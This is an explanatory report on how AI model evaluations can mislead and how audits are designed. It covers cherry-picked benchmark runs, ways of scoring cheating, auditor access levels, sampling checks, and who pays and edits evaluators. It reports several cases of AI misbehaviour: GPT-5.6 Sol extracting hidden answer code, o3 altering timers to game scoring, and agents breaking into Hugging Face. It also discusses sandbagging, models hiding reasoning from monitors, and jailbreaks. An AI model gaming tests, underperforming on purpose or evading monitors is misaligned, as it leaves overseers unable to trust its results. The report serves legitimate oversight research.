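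*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. If a company tries ten versions and releases the one that users like best, users get a better model, and the note describes helping with that choice as part of a benchmark's purpose. This is fair as long as the site measures what users want from a model when they use it elsewhere. Singh and colleagues doubt that it does. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

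LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had also said, in an early reply, that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that the company can still see all the scores before it decides which model to release.

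Both sides had an interest to protect, since Cohere competed on the ranking and LMArena ran it. But they agree that companies could test many versions and leave most of the scores unpublished. It is not known how often developers do the same with safety tests.

### One evaluation, three scores

A developer or evaluator can also change a result after all the runs have finished by scoring them differently. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

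| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. As a smaller example, suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks, honestly fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. The seemingly neutral choice of discarding the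 attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR published all three figures, in a post that OpenAI had to approve, and called none of them robust. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It judged that the model was not far more capable than the best existing systems, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A company could have published any one of the three figures alone and defended it.

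### Registering tests in advance

Before testing, a developer could commit to a plan by filing it with an outside body. The plan would name the tests, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the score that counts as dangerous. Readers could then compare the published results with the plan and notice if any were missing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a plan based on METR's standard rule would have made that rule's result, 11.3 hours, the main one before anyone knew what the alternatives would give.

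The same case shows why a plan should not be binding. METR did not trust the 11.3 figure either, and a developer that followed its plan by reporting that figure without comment would have misled its readers. Evaluators need to be able to depart from a plan when a model does something unexpected, provided they report both the planned result and the reason for the change.

Registration does little if the developer can run the test privately and register it only after seeing a good score. It helps only if the developer files before its staff have access to a testable model, or if someone can check the company's logs for earlier runs. Even then, a developer that commits to publishing a result before knowing it can't hide a bad one, so it may register fewer tests, just as it might run fewer under a legal duty to disclose.

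Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggests a way around this. They note that requiring firms to publish test results would do no harm if the government could perfectly control what firms test. For AI, regulators could prescribe a core set of tests for well-understood dangers and leave developers more freedom with exploratory tests. The gaps in the bicycle and mattress rules show that prescribing tests falls well short of perfect control.

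### Publishing every run, or repeating one

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish all scores, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The limit alone would reduce the bias but not remove it, because picking the best of three still adds 0.85 standard deviations to the score on average, compared with 2 for the best of 27. Publishing every score would let readers remove the bias by averaging the scores or adjusting for how many there are.

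The difficulty with safety tests is deciding what counts as a run. Staff discard attempts because a server crashed or a task was broken, often rightly. But if they can decide this after seeing the score, they can use these reasons to drop results they dislike. Publishing a log of discarded runs with reasons would help, and an auditor could check a sample of it. But a full log could reveal unreleased models to competitors, and a company may hesitate to try unusual tests if every clumsy first attempt becomes public.

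An easier remedy is to repeat the test once on the chosen model and publish the new score, whatever it is. In the example with a true score of 50, the best of ten runs averages 56.2, but a fresh run of the same model averages 50 again. New votes on Chatbot Arena have essentially the same effect. Repeating the test corrects for luck but not for an easy test or weak elicitation, because the repeat would have the same faults.

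### Audit cards

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of the background that an evaluation report should give:

- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
- how they ran the evaluation and how to interpret its scores
- what access to the model, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid, including conflicts of interest
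- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections

The card should also state the reasons for the chosen methods, the assumptions behind them and their limits.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, on how fully they gave this information, from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for its methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Reports from a single company could differ widely, with averages from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents. The sample predates the longer reviews of 2026, some of which give much more detail about access. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens by describing METR's confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's right of approval.

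The scores measure openness, not quality. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and justified this, would get full marks for that item. Readers can therefore learn from a card that an evaluator had a conflict of interest, but this doesn't make the evaluator more independent. The card would help most with elicitation, because a reader who learns that testers had two days and one attempt per task can discount a low score. It would not expose an unreported run unless it also required the total number of runs and someone checked that figure.

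### Keeping the questions secret

Evaluators can keep test questions out of a model's training data by withholding them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when evaluators do this across a market.

The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Every company has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and independent work. Each benchmark weights these abilities differently. The companies cannot see the weights, so they try to infer them from their scores. In some runs, language models make the organisations' strategic decisions, and in others fixed rules determine them. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the abilities they need.

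Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a company's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. Switching to private questions and weights narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded. For example, a company with 90 in reasoning and 60 in communication scores 75 on a test that weights them equally, which matches the satisfaction of customers who also weight them equally. A private version that gives reasoning 80% of the weight would raise the score to 84 without changing those customers' satisfaction.

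The simulation also assumes that a published score never falls, because each company keeps its best result so far. Companies can still select their best results this way when the test questions are secret.

Dave and colleagues call their simulation "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". By showing that a result follows from a set of assumptions, it can refute the claim that private tests always bring scores closer to what customers experience. But it cannot be used to estimate how often private tests fail in the real market, because its designers set the customers' needs by hand and the size of the gap between scores and experience depends partly on how they defined it. It also measures customer satisfaction, which may have little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

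Keeping a test's questions secret also protects the test less the more often a developer uses it. A developer that submits successive versions of a model and learns each score can keep changing the model until it passes, without ever seeing a question. METR raised a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly open and therefore easy to detect. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because further training might have taught them to evade detection. It added that a conventional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

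## What an auditor must see to check a claim

A developer may claim that its model refuses to help with weapons, that the model lacks a certain ability, that it did not learn during training to hide its reasoning, or that staff ran every test the company's policy requires. An auditor who can only send the model questions can look for cases where it doesn't refuse, but cannot check how the company trained it or which tests staff ran. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels that later proposals have built on.

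### Queries only

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. This is enough to show that safeguards can fail, since one successful attack proves it. It is also enough to check narrow claims, such as a score on a fixed set of questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, rates the claims covered by Singapore's AI Verify scheme as routinely verifiable because they concern bounded properties, such as robustness to specified inputs.

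Queries are much weaker evidence that a failure does not exist. If one request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an auditor who tries 1,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of finding one that does. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study the parts of a system separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the auditor cannot tell what would happen if the filter failed.

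Even repeating a published test can be difficult. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 identifies the tested models only by family, while customers use dated versions of them. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which version produced the published safety scores.

### Inside the model

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while handling a request). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further) and calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. Grey-box access gives only part of this, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

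Gradients make attacks more efficient because the auditor can calculate which changes make a forbidden answer more likely instead of guessing. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish that a person writing requests by hand would be very unlikely to find. Fine-tuning helps the auditor distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that only refuses to. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

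They also give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model must look for flattery in its answers. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also check them for any trace of the user's politics. Finding none is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics than finding no flattery in the answers.

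Google argued to the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they accept that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect and that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts people write by hand. White-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internals, therefore supplements input-output testing but does not replace it.

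### Documents, data and staff

An auditor with a model's complete weights still doesn't know whether the test questions were in its training data, how many runs staff discarded or what other models the company has. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, which includes code, training data, internal test results and technical help from staff. This access also lets auditors concentrate on whatever the company's own tests left out.

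Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company:

- The auditor examines a well-controlled public product, while a riskier internal model has wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, tool or setting after the audit.
- Each component is safe when tested alone, but the combination is not.
- The public product is secure, but the weights are poorly protected against theft.

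To rule these out, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

Some claims also concern systems that a company cannot easily send to anyone, such as its monitoring of the AI agents that work inside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Auditors who work on site may still lack access to the model. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not query the model involved.

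### Fifteen days with o3

Time limits what an auditor can do with any of this access. OpenAI's system card for o3, a model released in April 2025, reports that METR's evaluation lasted 15 days. METR tested earlier versions of the model and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. In one task, making code run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer.

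METR saw no sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in o3's outputs, but sandbagging might not have shown up there. METR would probably have needed access to the model's internal reasoning to detect it reliably. METR judged that o3 did not pose significant catastrophic risks. It also judged that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a dimension of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix errors and run the tests again, so they are less likely to miss a danger or to overstate one. But the developer then has to assign staff to support them for longer, and may have to delay the release.

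METR has since received much more information, but not much more time. In February 2025, it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. For GPT-5 that summer, it had three weeks, saw the model's reasoning in some of the tests, and received all the key background information it asked for. By June 2026, METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

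Other evaluators have had less access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

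The timing of access also matters. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed, because the model could have been stolen or caused harm inside OpenAI before METR received it. METR therefore wants assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress. It thought its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably hold for a better model if the improvement was no larger than that from o3 to GPT-5.

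### What only OpenAI could tell METR

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. That interval covers measurement error but not the possibility that METR tested the model under misleading conditions. METR used its assurance checklist to ask OpenAI about those conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers, and the right-hand column below shows what the opposite answer would have implied.

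| OpenAI's answer | What the opposite would have implied |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. | The score could understate what the model would do once someone removed the suppression. |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | Innocent-looking reasoning would be little evidence of good behaviour. |
| METR's measurements fitted the trend in effective training compute. | A score well below the trend would suggest hidden ability or weak elicitation. |
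| There was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. | METR's monitor might have missed warning signs. |
| No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results. | OpenAI would already have had grounds to doubt the result. |
| No known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance. | OpenAI's own staff could have been getting far more from the model. |

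METR could not have gotten most of these answers by running more tests. If OpenAI had a private tool that tripled GPT-5's time horizon, the relevant figure would have been 6 hours 45 minutes, well outside METR's interval. Repeating the same tests without the tool would still have given about 2 hours 15 minutes.

The answer about training pressure determined how much METR could learn from reading the model's reasoning. METR's automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. Suppose that before this check there was a 5% chance that the model was sandbagging. If the monitor catches 90% of sandbagging models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If training had taught such models to hide their intentions, so that the monitor caught only 10% of them, the same result would lower it only to about 4.5%.

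This background information made METR much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. But "no known technique" covers only what the people who answered knew, and "no direct pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure. A company can also give a wrong answer in good faith, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it first answered a similar question, so an auditor should ask who answered, which teams they consulted and which records they checked.

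### Four levels of assurance

People who read an audit's conclusion need to know how much the auditor saw. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The examples in the table paraphrase theirs.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions with filters on and off, reasoning traces, some private information | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack." | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
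| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across departments | "We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure." | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size." | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
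| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it." | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chip supplies |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and should be able to catch a company that publishes only its favourable results. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. The last two dates depend on heavy investment starting soon. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit,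 $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

Audits do not always fit a single level. METR's work on AI acceleration at Anthropic included the interviews and internal data of an AAL-2 audit, but METR did not rerun the company's tests. Calling it AAL-1 would understate what METR learned from the documents, and calling it AAL-2 would imply checks that METR did not make. A report that listed time, model access and information separately, as Charnock and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

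### Checking a sample of records

An AAL-2 auditor checks samples because checking everything would take too long. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of internal tests, 20 of which misreport the result. The auditor picks 100 records at random and compares each with the model's saved output. Comparing against saved output works better than rerunning the tests, because scores vary from run to run.

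The chance that the first of the 20 false records falls outside the sample is 900/1,000. If it does, the chance for the second is 899/999, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about a 12% chance that the sample misses every false record, so the auditor has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. The table shows this probability for other cases.

| False records among 1,000 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 200 |
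|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 88% falls to about 64%. The figures also assume that the company does not know in advance which records the auditor will pick.

If an auditor checks a random sample of 100 out of 1,000 records and finds no false ones, that is good evidence against widespread misreporting. If 29 or more records were false, the sample would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. But a company that wants to hide one alarming score needs to falsify only one record, and the sample would miss it nine times in ten. The auditor should therefore check every record that the release decision relied on and sample only the rest.

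### When a false report does not pay

The prospect of a check can also keep a company honest. A company that cares only about money will report truthfully if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting.

If the company would gain 10 by falsifying 20 records, and the auditor would catch it 88% of the time, a penalty above about 11.4 is enough to deter it. If the company could gain the same 10 by falsifying one decisive record, the auditor would catch it only 10% of the time, and the penalty must exceed 100. If the auditor examines only one release in four, the required penalties are four times as high.

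The penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment, and it deters only if somebody will impose it. If an auditor reports a false record only to the company's management, the company may lose nothing. Even a large fine may not deter a manager who would earn a bonus from the release and expects to leave before anyone notices. Penalties also do not prevent mistakes that staff do not know they are making.

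Checks are expensive, so it matters which claims auditors choose to verify. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem in 1979 with a model called costly state verification, in which a lender must pay for an inspection to see how well a borrower's business has done. If the lender cannot inspect at random, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it.

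Auditors could concentrate on reassuring claims, since reporting a danger usually places extra burdens on the developer. This approach does not work for every test, because a high score on a hacking test may also attract investors.

Townsend also found that random inspections can be cheaper than inspecting every doubtful report. If the penalty is 50 and the gain from lying is 10, the probability of detection must be above 20% to deter lying. If inspections catch 88% of the false reports they examine, an auditor would need to inspect about 23 of every 100 reassuring reports. This deterrent works only if the company believes the inspections will continue. After several years of clean results, inspections may look like a waste of money, and a company that expects them to stop has less reason to be honest.

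### Tests that nobody recorded

If staff ran 1,050 tests but kept records of only 1,000, an auditor who checks every record will still not find the 50 missing tests. Sampling the records therefore cannot show that they are complete, so the auditor needs evidence from another source to check that claim.

One such source is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's computing power was used for. If the company's chips did more work than its records explain, someone may have run something without reporting it. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically hard to do well and auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing use on trust. Compute accounting is also better suited to finding hidden training runs than hidden tests, because a single test usually needs far less computing power than training a large model and could easily fall below the size that auditors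 look for.

Employees may know about tests that left no record. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who report hidden activity. They also recommend that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) builds this into its ratings by making "inadequate access" the lowest of four grades. A system that receives this grade for any stage of its development receives it overall. The grade makes the gap visible to readers, who would have to notice for themselves if a system card omitted a result. But a company that has deleted a record can grant every request for access and still get a good grade.

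### Checking without revealing everything

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. An auditor who learns how a filter works could help someone defeat it, and auditors who visit several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

The least intrusive option is for the developer to answer only questions that both sides have agreed on, such as whether any run of a test exceeded the danger threshold. A yes or no reveals almost nothing to a competitor. However, the auditor has to know in advance what to ask and cannot follow up on an unexpected answer with new questions.

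Attestations also reveal little. Digital signatures could strengthen them by showing that nobody had altered a test result after the testing software produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined evaluation services that Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered to customers and found that none signed its results. Even a signed result could come from an easy test or be the best of ten runs.

Auditors can read sensitive documents or work with the model's weights in a secure room on the company's premises, without taking copies away. This protects secrets while letting auditors follow up on what they find, but it takes more of everyone's time. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms", and the people who enter them stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

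Technology may eventually make some visits unnecessary. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer could then run them on the real one. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let the two run a test without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing the questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

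Companies can combine these methods. Suppose a developer signs 40 statements about its tests, and the auditor picks four at random to check against the original records in a secure room. If one statement is false, the auditor has a 10% chance of checking it, so a penalty of more than ten times the gain would deter the lie. The company has to be ready to prove all 40 statements, even though the auditor sees the evidence for only four.

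Evaluators also need to show that they can keep secrets. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and allows only the researchers working on that evaluation to see the model's answers. Its staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Such rules make companies more willing to share information, but they limit what the best-informed people can tell the public.

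### Internal auditors who report to the board

A company could also have its own staff audit its safety work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who report directly to the board, so that the managers whose work they check cannot easily suppress their findings. Banks and listed companies already have internal audit departments. Because internal auditors have continuous access to private information, they could check whether staff follow the company's safety policy in everyday work, not only before a release.

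Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance (such as who can approve a release). Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date quickly as people discover new attacks. An annual model audit would also miss most releases, because major models appear roughly every 110 days. Governance changes more slowly, so an annual review of who can overrule a safety team might still be useful.

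The company could employ all the auditors, hire an outside firm, or employ a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because the company can keep its most sensitive information with its own staff and still get outside expertise. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The board may learn the truth from an internal audit, but a customer who distrusts the company has little reason to trust auditors it employs.

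Internal audit could still make an outside audit cheaper. The internal auditors would check most of the records, and the outside auditor would recheck a random sample of their work. If the outside auditor found false records that the internal auditors had approved, it would have reason to distrust their other work and check far more records itself.

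## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

The developer usually chooses the auditor, sometimes pays for the work, and can often remove parts of the report before anyone else reads it. Each of these powers gives the developer some control over what the public learns, so even an honest auditor with full access and correct findings may tell the public very little.

### What a paid certifier has reason to reveal

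Alessandro Lizzeri studied the effect of payment in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, a single certifier can measure the quality of any seller's product exactly. Before any seller hires it, the certifier announces its fee and how much it will tell buyers.

Suppose again that models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and customers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If the certifier promises to publish exact scores, its fee works like a fixed cost of disclosure, so only developers whose models are worth more than twice the fee will pay it. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.25. Half of the developers then pay, and it earns 12.5 from every 100 developers.

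The certifier can earn almost four times as much by publishing only the fact that a developer hired it. If customers assume the worst of any developer without a certificate, an uncertified model sells for nothing and a certified one sells for the average price of 0.5, so every developer will pay nearly 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier measures every model and collects almost 50 from every 100 developers, but customers know no more than they did before.

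Customers may want to avoid some models because using them would do more harm than good. The certifier then refuses to certify those models, and its certificate means only that using a model is better than using none.

This result depends on the certifier having no rivals and caring only about its fees. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition also lets sellers pick the best rating they receive. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this can make published credit ratings too favourable even if every rating agency is honest. The problem is worse for complex products, because honest raters disagree more about them.

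In the earlier example, the customer would buy at 95% confidence, and a pass from one outside evaluator raised their confidence to 95.5%. Suppose the developer can privately try three such evaluators and publish one pass. Each evaluator misses 40% of flawed models, so if they miss flaws independently, a flawed model has about a 78% chance of passing at least once. A customer who knows this will be only 92% confident after seeing a pass and will not buy, even though none of the evaluators has done anything wrong.

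### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in India measured what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit an outside audit of their emissions every year. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to stop about half of 473 plants, selected at random, from choosing and paying their auditors. The other plants kept the old system.

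Over two years, the experiment changed several things at once at the selected plants. Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of about 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

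Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since it needs only a fund and someone to run it. Random assignment would be harder because the field has few qualified evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery across the whole field would often assign the wrong experts. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

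Choosing auditors by lottery within each speciality could still help. If three groups can test a model for deception, a lottery prevents the developer from picking the most lenient one or dropping a group that criticised it last time. This works only if the developer cannot refuse the result, and at present each developer decides which auditors get access.

Re-checks don't need many evaluators, because one group can repeat a sample of another's work. A second pollution reading from the same chimney gives a fairly clear answer, but a second AI evaluation may not. OpenAI and AISI tested the same two models and ranked them in opposite orders, and both may have been right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly prove or disprove.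 Re-checks would work best on narrow facts, such as whether a monitoring system covered a particular group of AI agents. In a small field, evaluators may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues they expect to work with again.

### Money and access

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

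Other evaluators take developers' money. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This condition removes the incentive to sell a particular finding, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Accenture for this work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, which gives it some protection that a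 small evaluator would lack. But Accenture has built so much of its own work on Claude that it also has an interest in other people trusting Claude.

Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty when it announced the arrangement. It said it would pay because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, but that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which is close to the Gujarat solution. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

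Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack (CNBC reports this in METR's case), and both groups stood by their findings. But they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also told readers that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were shaped by a concern that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

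An evaluator that cares only about the public can still have reason to soften a report. Suppose it expects to carry out four more reviews of a company, all equally useful, and a harshly worded report would raise the chance that the company shuts it out of all of them by 25 percentage points. Publishing the harsh version would then mean one fewer review on average, so the evaluator will soften any criticism it considers less valuable to the public than one review. Central funding would not change this, because the evaluator would still risk losing access.

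The same investigation shows why evaluators value goodwill. OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and came back twice, for six days in total, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

### Who has the last word on the text

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt treated anything an evaluator learned from an unreleased model as confidential, including the evaluator's own results. Another made the agreement's terms confidential too, so evaluators would have needed permission to explain the rules they worked under.

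METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The post described the model's frequent cheating, so OpenAI allowed at least one unwelcome finding to be published. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked an entire report, because the evaluator might not be free to say so.

In September 2026 both companies promised evaluators more editorial independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

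The private negotiations went differently, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. They said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source said the companies had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would leave companies with fewer evaluators to choose from, because a few dozen people do much of the work in the field.

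Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them, which confirms part of the story. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic's position had shifted by October 8.

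OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This power is narrower than the one in its published contracts and the one METR worked under in June. OpenAI may have changed its policy since, or it may have meant that it uses its right of approval only to make redactions.

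### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work inside the company. Reuters reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact material, and they can object publicly. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

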